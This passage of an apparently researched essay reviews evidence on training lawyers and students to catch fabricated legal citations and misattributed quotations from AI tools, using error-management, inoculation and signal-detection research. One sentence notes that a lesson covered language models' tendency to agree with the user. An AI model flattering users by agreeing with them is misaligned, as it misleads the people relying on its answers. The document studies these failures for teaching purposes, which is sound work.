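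Bledow and colleagues attribute the gain to attention. People who heard about failures listed more lessons from each story, and that accounted for their better scores. The gain was larger among people who agreed with statements such as "My mistakes help me to improve my work". The regression results suggest that it disappeared among people who saw little value in mistakes, and a profession that punishes mistakes may contain many such people.

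These students took the test in the same room, straight after an hour of training, and nobody tried to hide anything from them. Evidence from practice is rarer. Bledow and colleagues describe a study of 71 heart and chest surgeons over ten years and more than 6,500 procedures. It found that surgeons learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. Patient deaths are a much more serious measure than a written exercise. However, the failures were not randomly assigned, and surgeons who see a colleague's patient die also know the colleague and the operation, whereas a lawyer in Leeds reading about a sanction in Kentucky would know neither the lawyer nor the case.

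### Making the mistake oneself

In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance, and the trainer encourages them to make errors and treat them as useful. Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found an average effect size of 0.44 in favour of this method over other training. The effect was 0.56 on tasks after the training, and 0.80 when those tasks differed in structure from the ones people had practised. The 0.80 result is encouraging for teaching students to detect fabricated authorities unlike the ones they practised on.

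People often perform worse while they are learning this way. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the same analysis, includes an experiment in which people trained to avoid errors did better during practice but worse on new tasks. A teacher who judges the method by scores at the end of class could easily drop it for the wrong reason.

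The dissertation also found larger effects, averaging 0.57, on tasks that give clear feedback. Most research on error management has studied people learning to use software, where a program usually shows at once that a command has failed. A lawyer who accepts an invented quotation gets no such immediate feedback, and the first sign of trouble may be a court order months later.

A teacher therefore has to supply the feedback. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) point out that people who get a test question wrong and receive no correction rarely answer it correctly when tested again. In *An integrated model of learning from errors*, Zhang and Fiorella divide the process into generating an error and then detecting and correcting it. Learners detect and correct an error by comparing their answer with a correct one, so an exercise sheet needs an answer key.

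Studying other people's failures seems to be a partial substitute for failing oneself. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2021) describes early indications that students who look at others' failed attempts before a lesson learn more than students who go straight to the lesson, but less than those who first try and fail themselves. If that holds for citations, reading a sanctions opinion before the lesson should prepare students well, and accepting a false quotation in a class exercise should prepare them better.

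People can also learn by making errors on purpose. UMPI's *Improve Learning* summarises an experiment by Qiang, Ma and Li (2025) in which students reread and underlined material, wrote down what they remembered, or invented plausible conceptual errors and corrected them. A week later, the students who had invented errors outperformed those who had recalled the material by 0.51 standard deviations and those who had reread it by 1.00. A law teacher could ask students to write a believable but false account of a real holding and then correct it from the opinion. Students would have to read the opinion closely to do this, as they would for a support check.

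### Whether fabricated citations are like other errors

None of these experiments used citations, and fabricated authority differs from the errors in them in ways that could weaken the result.

One difference is that a fake citation does not show the reader how to detect it. In the coffee shop story, anyone who hears why the business failed also learns what the owner should have done. A student who reads that *Varghese* was invented learns that Steven Schwartz should have checked, but may still not know how. Students learn little about checking from sanctions opinions, because judges write at length about what lawyers did wrong and only briefly about how somebody found out. *Mata* records more of the checking than most decisions do. The teacher has to add the successful check and show the searches on screen.

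Hindsight is a harder problem. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than the others did, gave more weight to the details that fitted it, and were largely unaware that knowing the result had influenced them.

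Students can make the same mistake with cases they know are fake. Once a class knows that *Varghese* is false, the change of plaintiff halfway through seems impossible to miss, and students conclude that they would have caught it. They may also treat an innocent error as evidence of fabrication. "Fuentes v. Shervin" is a human's misspelling of a real case name, but if a teacher shows it to a class and says that the case is invented, several students will probably explain how the spelling gave it away.

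Students get a set of citations without knowing which are false, and write down a verdict on each before the teacher reveals the answers. The possible verdicts should include "not yet established", with a note of what the student would open next, because this is often the correct answer after one failed search. Writing the verdict down makes it harder for students to believe afterwards that they knew the answer all along. Wrong verdicts are also the kind of error that Metcalfe and colleagues found useful when a correction follows.

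Teachers can also present a whole case only up to the point of decision, as business schools often do. Students could receive two pages of LoDuca's brief without the case name and decide what to do with it that afternoon. Many students will have heard of *Mata*, so less famous filings work better.

This doesn't remove hindsight completely. People doing an exercise called "find the fake" already know there is a fake to find, but nobody tells them that in an office. Their classroom scores will therefore overstate how many fabrications they would catch at work.

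The other common objection is that the lawyers in a notorious case look foolish, which makes the case easy to remember but also makes it easy to think "I would never do that". Bledow and colleagues measured a similar effect when they asked people how easily they could put themselves in the manager's place. On a five-point scale, listeners to failure stories averaged 3.10 and listeners to success stories 3.69. Those who heard failure stories also felt less sympathy for the managers.

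In that study, how people felt about the managers was unrelated to how much they learned, so the distance did no visible harm. This is only partly reassuring, because the managers had made ordinary mistakes and had not been mocked in the newspapers. The test also came straight after the stories and covered the same kinds of management problem. A lawyer could pass an exam on *Mata* and still believe that the rule applies only to other people, and a test of knowledge would not reveal that belief.

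It helps to choose a less foolish protagonist, such as the experienced lawyer in *Farris*. Letting students fail before they read about him probably helps more, because students who have just accepted a false quotation cannot easily say that only careless people do. The teacher then has to treat the failure as normal, or students will spend the rest of the session defending their answers.

### What this supports in a course

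Every choice in the table below rests on inference from other fields. Some of the inferences are much shorter than others.

| Choice | Evidence | How far it has to stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Show beginners a complete, correct check before any fakes | Große and Renkl on probability; Barbieri and colleagues on mathematics | A short way for searching a database, further for judging a holding |
| Explain every error in detail | Alemdag and colleagues; Stark and colleagues on medical diagnosis | A short way, since diagnosis also means finding a hidden fault |
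| Pair two cases that share a fault and little else | Loewenstein and colleagues on negotiation | A long way in subject matter, but the negotiators also had to apply the lesson in a new setting |
| Have students commit to verdicts on unlabelled items, then correct them | Keith and Frese; Metcalfe and colleagues | Moderately far, because the teacher has to supply feedback that software gives by itself |
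| Prefer stories of failure to stories of success | Joung and colleagues; Bledow and colleagues | Moderately far, and from two small experiments |

Whether people should see a correct check first or fail first probably depends on what they already know, as it did in Große and Renkl's experiment. Self-represented litigants who have never opened a case-law database should watch somebody check a citation from start to finish before they see anything false. Lawyers with ten years' practice know how to look up a case. They mainly need to discover that they don't always do it, so they are better off starting with an unlabelled brief that contains a few false quotations. In a mixed class, the teacher can give everyone the same brief and give the beginners a worked check as well.

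## What warnings and inoculation change

In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire studied how people lose beliefs that nobody around them has ever questioned, which he called cultural truisms. One example was the belief that people should brush their teeth. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing has never had to answer one, so even a mediocre argument can shake their belief. McGuire modeled his remedy on vaccination. He gave people a weak argument against the belief along with its refutation, to prepare them for a stronger one.

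Zhang and Schmierbach, in *Comparing the efficacy of narrative and didactic inoculation*, describe the two parts of an inoculation. Threat is a warning that somebody may try to change the person's mind, which should make them want to defend themselves. Refutational preemption is a weak example of such an attempt, with a rebuttal, which should show them how. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, do not count a warning without an example as inoculation. By that rule, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and a court's reminder to check citations are only warnings. A handout that shows part of *Varghese* and explains what is wrong with it would count as inoculation.

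### Techniques, claims and sources

An inoculation can target a technique, a claim or a source. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues) calls an inoculation technique-based if it warns about a method of persuasion, whatever the subject, such as presenting an unqualified person as an expert. A fact-based inoculation corrects a particular false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tests a source-based inoculation, which gives people reasons to distrust whoever or whatever produced the text.

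All three approaches can be applied to fabricated authority, but each leaves a gap. Telling lawyers that *Varghese* is invented protects them only against that case. Telling them that chatbots invent cases helps only if they know a chatbot was involved, and in *Torres Campos* the opposing lawyer and the commissioner apparently didn't. A technique-based lesson covers the most ground, but it works best when readers can see the technique in the text, as they can with emotional language. They often can't tell from the text that a citation is invented, so the lesson has to teach them to look citations up.

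Most recent research has tested inoculation against manipulation techniques, often through games. In *Bad News*, a free browser game, players run a fake-news operation for about 15 minutes. They gather followers using six techniques, including impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Researchers call this active inoculation because players produce the weak examples of misinformation themselves.

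### Separating skill from suspicion

People who catch more fakes after a course may have learned to tell fakes from genuine authorities, or they may doubt everything more. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately.

The theory assumes that each citation gives the reader some impression of fakeness, strong or weak. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The reader flags every citation whose impression passes a cut-off. Discrimination, or discernment, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A teacher can calculate both from two percentages, the share of fakes the reader flags (hits) and the share of genuine items the reader flags (false alarms):

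d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means the reader leans towards accepting things, and a negative c means the reader leans towards flagging them.

Suppose a hypothetical reader flags 60% of fakes and 20% of genuine citations. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.1. After a course, the same reader flags 80% of fakes and 40% of genuine citations. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, d′ is unchanged. The table applies both sets of rates to 200 citations, ten of them fake.

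| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Fakes caught, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Genuine citations flagged, out of 190 | 38 | 76 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 200 | 158 | 122 |

The reader has become more suspicious and no more skilled. Two more fakes caught came with 38 more false alarms.

The mix of fakes and genuine items in a test can hide this. With ten of each, the reader's expected score is 14 correct verdicts both before and after. With nine fakes and three genuine items, the expected score rises from 65% to 75%, so a teacher who tests mainly with fakes will record progress when the reader has only become more suspicious.

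Subtracting false alarms from hits doesn't fully solve the problem either. A very trusting reader who flags 29% of fakes and 5% of genuine items also has a d′ of about 1.1, but the difference is 24 points, against 40 for the reader above. If the trusting reader began to answer like the other one, their score would rise by 16 points, but they would be no better at telling fakes from genuine items.

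d′ is harder to use in small classes. A student who flags all ten fakes has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a hit and one item, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. Even then, one student's d′ from twenty items is very rough, so it is safer to use d′ to compare whole groups.

### The argument over the games

The designers of the games reported that players became better at spotting misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five of the designers' studies. Players had rated the same kind of headlines and tweets before and after a game, and the original analyses mostly compared average ratings. One paper left the ratings of true items out of its main analysis, and another did not report them.

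People rated each item from 1 to 7, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could treat every point on the scale as a cut-off and plot hits against false alarms. The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a person will rate a random true item as more reliable than a random fake one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, and unlike d′ it doesn't assume bell curves of equal width.

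Across eight groups of players, the ability to tell true items from fake ones rose by 0.17 standard deviations. It rose by 0.09 across five comparison groups that played *Tetris* or nothing, and the difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Suspicion of all items rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a statistically significant difference of 0.41. In one experiment, 58 players were exactly as good at telling true from fake after the game as before, but much more likely to call items fake.

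The largest study, with 13,564 players, showed a small gain in discrimination between true and false items. However, it used only two true items, both about major news events. Few players would have doubted these before or after playing, so the game had little chance to make them seem less credible.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's finding of no gain in skill is less firm than their paper's title suggests. The 95% interval around the difference of 0.08, calculated from their figures, is roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a modest real improvement would also fit the data.

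The games' designers had themselves noticed a drop in trust in real news. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) found that trust fell in one experiment and with one set of headlines in a second, but rose with a different set. They thought the particular headlines might be responsible.

Leder and colleagues, a team that includes some of the designers, then tried to fix the problem with feedback. In their first experiment, 191 people rated twelve tweets, played *Bad News* and rated twelve new ones. Half of them learned after each new rating whether they had been right and which technique, if any, the tweet used. A week later everyone rated the original tweets again. The feedback group trusted the fakes less and the real items more than those who had only played the game. In later tests with players of the live games,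 the gain came mainly from players accepting real news.

Each set contained nine fakes and three real items, so the result for real news rests on very little evidence. Only people who gave extreme ratings received praise, which could have taught them to use the ends of the scale. Leder and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these components, and report that several kinds of feedback helped.

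Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, consider these gains small, at 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations in the three surveys built into *Bad News*. Their experiment followed up an Indian study of 1,002 people that had found an unusually large gain of 0.45. They gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, but half saw the original "after" set first, in case one set was easier. Discrimination did not improve (the change was 0.04). Even the participants who saw the headlines in the original order did no better after the game, so easier headlines alone can't explain the earlier result.

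The broader reviews are more favourable to inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 and raised that of real information by 0.20. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both helped people tell misinformation from real information, without making them more suspicious in general.

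Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fakes with unrealistically obvious signs, adding more of them doesn't help. He also points to a study by an independent team, Hoes and colleagues, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false information. Seabrooke and colleagues write that, in the studies that Lu's team and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham both analysed, Lu's team also appeared to find that inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news.

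The gains may also be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who received an inoculation about accuracy became slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action. They were no better at judging true statements for delay, or statements for action, whether true or false.

The two camps agree that people need feedback on their answers, which is the most useful point for someone designing a course. Seabrooke and colleagues favour training in which people judge many examples and learn each time whether they were right. They suggest that *Bad News* might fail because players spend little time on recognising true news, and because some of its six techniques, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. A lesson on fake citations could easily make both mistakes. If students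 see only fabricated cases like *Varghese*, they may decide that a neat reporter citation with a recent year is a warning sign, when real citations normally look like that.

### Warnings about text from AI

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice errors in a chatbot's answers. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People who doubt an answer may not check it, and those who do may rely on it even when the check fails. Steven Schwartz, for example, tried and failed to verify *Varghese* but relied on the case anyway.

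Spearing and colleagues found the same separation in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. In the first, 603 people read either a harmless article or a one-sided article written by ChatGPT favouring trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everybody. Some readers first saw a 174-word passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false, and others saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer afterwards.

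The passage lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but the disclaimer had no significant effect on that trust. Neither made people agree less with the article's claims. The article was about as persuasive when attributed to a human author as when attributed to ChatGPT.

The second experiment, with 620 people, tested something closer to fabricated authority. Its article cited experts, statistics and quotations that ChatGPT had invented, including a study by a non-existent Professor Michael Roberts at a non-existent conference. Some readers first saw a longer warning that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attach them to real or fake experts, which described the article almost exactly. Trust in AI fell again, but the article's influence fell by only 0.25 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

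Another group read the article and then a 77-word debunking explaining that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. The debunking reduced the article's influence by 0.36, a significant reduction. Only people who got both the warning and the debunking ended up with views the researchers could not distinguish from those of people who had never read the article.

The debunked and warned groups did not differ significantly, so the data don't support the conclusion that debunking works and warning doesn't. The experiment also measured agreement with views on economic policy, which people may hold for reasons unrelated to Professor Roberts. Nobody asked participants whether he existed or gave them time to search for him, so a lawyer with a database might have made better use of the same warning.

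*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* gave 400 people either a misleading AI-written article about nanoparticles in sunscreen or a neutral one. Some first read a passage on how AI text can mislead, and others read the passage and did an educational activity. The passage alone reduced the misleading article's influence, and adding the activity reduced it further, but some influence remained in both cases. Together with the economics experiments, this suggests that reading a warning has a small effect, which a study of ordinary size may miss, and that adding an activity makes the effect larger.

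Chun and colleagues tested an inoculation against fake experts, the tactic closest to fabricated authority, on 3,007 Americans. The text explained how the tobacco industry had used people without relevant expertise to dispute the risks of smoking, and warned that others do the same with climate change and genetically modified food. Afterwards, 92.8% of those who had read it could name the tactic. They were less likely to choose headlines that quoted fake experts, but no more likely to choose headlines that quoted real ones. When they read a full misleading article, the inoculation gave them no detectable protection, a failure that a class quiz on the tactic would have missed.

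The warning people see most often is "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Kıyak and colleagues tested it on medical students who were using ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses, in a trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe. Students who saw the warning followed the chatbot's advice about as much as students who did not. The trial measured how much advice they took, so it gives little evidence about whether they rejected wrong advice in particular. Still, the warning is unlikely to have made students more careful if it didn't change what they did.

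Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. More specific warnings seem to work better, though the evidence is limited. In one study, people who were told where an AI system tends to fail were better at catching its errors in three different tasks. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably because they made checking easier, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

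A more specific warning for lawyers could be that a research tool may cite a real case but invent the quotation, so they should search the opinion for the quoted words. With that warning, John Farris's lawyer would have known to search for the three passages in his brief.

### Stories, explanations and forgetting

Teachers of legal ethics often rely on a frightening story. Zhang and Schmierbach compared stories with plain explanation by giving 296 American adults one of four texts before showing them misinformation about climate change. The texts were a story about the harm of failing to recognise misinformation, a hopeful story about succeeding, a plain explanation of the techniques, and an irrelevant text.

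The researchers expected the stories to make people feel more threatened, but the plain explanation did so more than either story. The three inoculations did not differ significantly in how much people argued back against the misinformation, believed it or wanted to share it. With about 74 people in each group, the experiment would have missed small differences. The results fit poorly with the finding by Bledow and colleagues that stories of failure teach more than stories of success, but their students were applying advice to a new case, not resisting a false message.

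Feeling threatened may not matter much. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* traced players' gains to what they had learned about persuasion tactics and found no similar role for perceived threat. If that carries over to law, a session that spends forty minutes on fines and ten on how to check a quotation would be better with those times reversed.

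The gains from that five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up test, and forgetting is a general problem. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on it with 11,759 Americans. According to *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics, the effect of the game *Bad News* was no longer statistically significant after nine days. By about thirty days, the effect of a written text had weakened so much that the result was inconclusive. In the last experiment, a short video still had an effect at thirty days. The steepest loss came in the first few days.

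How well people remembered the content was the best predictor of how long they stayed resistant. Some participants in the last experiment received a second video, or booster, at about ten days. A booster that repeated how to spot manipulation preserved the whole effect at thirty days. Repeating the original video, or only its warning about the threat, preserved roughly 86% of it. Up to 60% of participants dropped out of one of the experiments, and those who stayed may also have been more likely to remember the content, so these figures could overstate the effect.

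Boosters take little effort to try. A bar association that runs a yearly ethics session could send members a one-minute reminder ten days later, asking them to look for one quotation in one opinion. Lawyers who check citations every week probably need this less than people who rarely check anything, because each check rehearses the method.

The extra suspicion also fades. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of one *Bad News* experiment, it had disappeared after nine weeks among people who had taken no tests in between.

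### Whether general suspicion is a failure

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that making people more suspicious may do harm if they get no better at telling true from false. In their view, rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines, which leads people to refuse vaccination, is worse than believing that 5G phone masts cause the disease, which leads some to vandalise masts. Seabrooke and colleagues add that most people see far more true news than false, so a general rise in doubt mainly makes them doubt true news.

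The same can happen with authorities. Suppose a chatbot gives a tenant without a lawyer a real decision that would stop her eviction. If a library leaflet has taught her that chatbots invent cases, and she doesn't know how to look one up, she may drop her best argument. The leaflet has protected her from a sanction, but she may lose her flat because of it.

Lawyers are in a different position because they already have a professional duty to check every authority in a filing. If a lawyer looks up all 200 citations in the invented example, it makes no difference how many looked suspicious. A lawyer who checked only the suspicious ones would still benefit from the extra doubt. It would expose two more fakes and add 38 false alarms, which would take just under two hours to check at three minutes each. That is worthwhile whenever missing a fake is worse than spending about an hour on 19 needless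 searches. The $5,000 penalty in *Mata* was far worse than losing an hour, even before counting the damage to the lawyers' reputations.

This defence of suspicion assumes that people who doubt a citation will look it up, and the evidence for this is thin. Blanchard and colleagues found that researchers nearly always measure reliance and seldom directly measure whether people check. In the economics experiments, people trusted AI less but still took in the article's content. A lawyer can leave a seminar convinced that chatbots are dangerous and still sign the next brief without reading it, particularly if a colleague wrote it.

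The news experiments also asked people to judge stories on sight, whereas the main gain with citations comes from looking them up. Suppose that searching a free archive exposes 99% of invented cases but fails to find 10% of genuine ones, about the share missing from CourtListener. That gives a d′ of about 3.6, against 1.1 for the reader in the example. Typing a citation number into a search box would then improve detection more than any warning or game has.

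If a first search misses 10% of genuine citations, it would fail to find about 19 in a brief that contains 190. A reader who expects fraud is more likely to stop there and accuse the other side of inventing them. So a course that encourages students to doubt citations also has to teach them to keep looking when the first search fails, and a test should record how many students call a hard-to-find case fake.

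Checking for misrepresented authority takes longer because lawyers have to read the cited passages. At five minutes each, the passages for 200 citations would take nearly 17 hours, and many lawyers will not read them all. General suspicion doesn't help them choose which to read, because it applies equally to every citation. Training them to tell which citations are more likely to be misrepresented is therefore worthwhile, but none of the experiments on news or AI text has measured that skill.

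### When fakes are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects, a task that resembles screening luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. After later experiments, the same laboratory attributed most of this increase to a change in people's cut-off for reporting a tool. People could still see the tools as well as before, but they needed more evidence before saying one was there.

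Signal detection theory predicts a shift in that direction from anyone who tries to be right as often as possible. If *p* is the share of items that are fake, the best cut-off is

c = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

With 10 fakes in 200 citations, and a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the part in square brackets is 19. Its natural logarithm is 2.94, and dividing by a d′ of 1.09 gives a cut-off of about 2.7. A reader with that cut-off catches fewer than 2% of the fakes but is still right about 95% of the citations. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is zero. Readers who rarely meet a fake, and are not told when they miss one, have good reason to drift towards accepting everything.

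Training sets with many fakes make people more suspicious, because people adjust to how often fakes turn up. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that most of the game studies tested people on far more fakes than true items. Some of the suspicion measured in those studies may therefore have come from the tests. A lawyer who spends an afternoon on an exercise in which half the citations are false will finish it wary, but most of that wariness will probably be gone after a month and several hundred genuine citations.

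Practice sets full of fakes are still useful, because a student who meets one fake in a hundred citations gets almost no practice at handling one. In the later experiments on rare targets, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a sensible cut-off when targets became rare again. For citations, students could practise on a half-fake set with answers and repeat this briefly from time to time. The test should be a separate set that looks like real work, such as a 40-citation brief with one or two errors, and the teacher should tell students that it may contain no errors. Ten students will meet too few fakes in one such brief to give a reliable score, so the results have to come from a large group or several briefs.

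How far the effect applies to citations depends on the reader's task. Searching a database for 925 F.3d 1339 gives the same result whether fakes are common or rare. But noticing that a quotation sounds slightly wrong, or reading a holding closely enough to see that the other side won, is much more like looking for a tool in a crowded picture.

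## Lessons on AI fabrication that have been tested

Most of the evidence on learning from failures and warnings comes from firefighters, negotiators and players of browser games. A few researchers have taught people about AI fabrication and then looked at how they used a chatbot. These studies are small, and several have no comparison group, but they come closest to testing whether people who know that a chatbot can invent sources will check the sources it gives.

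### What students knew and what they checked

In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues describe a 2.5-hour lesson they taught in June 2025 during a three-week summer course for high-school students. Thirty students took the course, and 19 consented to be in the study. Most of them already used language models often or always, and before the course all 19 agreed that such models can produce false information.

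They knew much less about when and why this happens. Only one could describe the knowledge cut-off, the date after which a model has no training data. Three could describe how predicting likely words can produce a false statement or a source that doesn't exist. The lesson covered both problems and models' tendency to agree with the user, then remedies, mainly using web search tools and checking answers against other sources.

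Before and after the lesson, the students did two ten-minute tasks, using any of a set of chatbots and anything else on the web. In the first task they answered questions about events too recent for the chatbots to know, such as whether Beyoncé had brought her latest tour to Chicago. In the second they picked a side in a debate and found ten links to support it. Li and colleagues logged what students did on the task page and used their written reflections to fill in what the logs missed. They counted a set of ten links as unchecked if even one led to a source that did not exist.

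| Out of 19 students | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Could describe the knowledge cut-off | 1 | 16 |
| Could describe how word prediction produces false text | 3 | 18 |
| Accepted a chatbot's answer about the news without checking | 9 | 1 |
| Submitted at least one source that did not exist | 7 | 4 |

Students' knowledge rose sharply after the lesson, and so did their checking on the news questions. Their checking of sources, the skill a lawyer needs, improved much less. Seven students submitted a non-existent source before the lesson and four did afterward. Three students did so both times, so four stopped and one started. If the lesson had no effect and those five had changed at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 37% of the time. Three of the four who submitted a non-existent source after the lesson had also checked their answers to the news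 questions that time.

The study has no control group of students who did both rounds of tasks without the lesson in between, so even the large improvement on the news questions could have other explanations. Students who do a task, take a lesson on hallucination and then do a similar task can guess what the teacher is looking for. The second round also had only two news questions instead of four, which gave students fewer chances to make mistakes. Judging by their first-round scores, about six of the nine students who made mistakes in that round would have made at least one on two equally hard questions, even if they had learned nothing. Only one did, so the shorter test accounts for some of the improvement but probably not most of it.

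The other problem is that students got feedback on their answers but not on their links. After the first round, the teachers went through the answers to the news questions, so students who had trusted a chatbot found out that it was wrong. Four of them gave this as their reason for changing, and one wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me." But a student who had submitted three dead links could start the second round believing that all ten had been fine.

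The two tasks therefore differ in feedback as well as in subject, and the improvement on the news questions may come more from those few minutes of correction than from the rest of the lesson. That would fit the research on error management training, where people learned most from their mistakes on tasks that gave clear feedback. But the tasks also differ in effort, as Li and colleagues point out. Typing a question into a search engine is no harder than typing it into a chatbot, while opening ten links is tedious. Telling students which of their links were dead, without changing anything else, would have separated the two explanations with almost no extra work.

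Before the lesson, students' knowledge had little to do with their behaviour. Of the 18 students who could not describe the knowledge cut-off, 11 used a search engine or checked the chatbot's answer, while the one student who could describe it did neither.

The wording of the chatbot's answer seemed to matter more. When it stated an answer outright, students checked 3 times out of 16. When it mentioned its limits or advised them to look elsewhere, they checked 6 times out of 10. These numbers are small, and the students may also have been less sure about the questions on which the chatbot hedged. Still, a warning attached to a specific answer may well work better than the permanent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which most users have stopped reading. A model that invents a citation usually presents it without such a warning, though.

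### When checking is part of the assignment

The students in Chicago had no instruction to check their links. Teachers at two universities did tell their students to check, but the final work still contained false material.

Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, reported on his course in *Borderline disaster* (2025, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*). His students wrote a policy submission to the government on the legal and ethical problems of driverless vehicles. They could use AI if they supported its output with credible sources and described how they had used it. Over a few sessions they practised writing prompts, recognising the tools' limits and verifying output, and got feedback on their attempts. Of the 72 students, 28 let him study their assignments.

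In LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, Alimardani writes that wholly invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for something it did not contain. One student wrote that driverless vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The prediction in the source applied only to shared robot taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student correctly reported that a manufacturer's driverless trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material, but added that this happened in 2021–22, a period that does not appear in the source.

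Both sentences would pass a check that the cited source exists and a quick look at its subject. They are the academic equivalent of the errors in *Farris*, where every case was real and on the right point of law.

Alimardani calls his explanation "verification drift". Users start out cautious, knowing that the tool can be wrong, but gradually come to trust it as they read page after page of fluent, mostly accurate text, until checking seems unnecessary. The lawyer in *Farris* is a plausible example. He spent six hours improving a draft without looking up the three passages that turned out to be false. *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Legg, McNamara and Alimardani, 2025) uses verification drift to help explain why lawyers and self-represented litigants file fake law, along with automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer over one's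 own judgement.

The Wollongong study doesn't test this explanation, because Alimardani read finished assignments and the students' notes on how they had worked, which can't show when a student stopped checking. If trust builds up over a session, students would check the first sources more often than the last ones, and a log of the pages they opened would show this.

A simpler explanation also fits these assignments. Students may have clicked on each source, seen a real report on driverless vehicles and moved on. That would produce few invented sources and many misused ones, even if their trust in the tool never changed. Drifting trust calls for checks at fixed points, however confident the writer feels by then, while students who only check that a source exists need to learn to read the cited passage.

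The study also had no untrained group. *Borderline disaster* concludes in its abstract that instruction and guided practice alone may not be enough, which is fair, since errors remained, but the training may still have prevented many others. Invented sources could be rare in these assignments because the students had learned to look for them, or because the tools seldom produced them. The 28 volunteers may also have been more careful than the 44 students who kept their work out of the study.

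Alimardani took several hours per assignment to find the errors. He admits that he overlooked some at first and would probably have missed many if he had not been doing the study. This makes it hard to give students the kind of correction that seems to have worked in Chicago, because a teacher who marks seventy freely chosen essays can't tell every student which sentences go beyond their sources. A set of citations with known errors solves that problem, because the teacher does the slow reading only once.

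Alimardani recommends that lawyers study cases in which other lawyers filed fabricated material. He hopes that following their peers' thinking will make them more sceptical. The University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* quotes him also advising university teachers to show students real examples of misleading or invented output.

He has no results for this proposal, and the best reason to doubt it is in his own article, which notes that some of the lawyers who filed fakes already knew what had happened to others. He compares them to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who steer towards the Sirens, and recommends doing what Odysseus did, which was to have himself tied to the mast before he could hear the song. For a law firm, that might mean a rule, agreed before anyone starts drafting, that nobody signs a brief until a second person has opened every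 source. The cases could help persuade lawyers to accept such a rule. Remembering them is less likely to be enough when a lawyer is working late with a good draft and a deadline an hour away.

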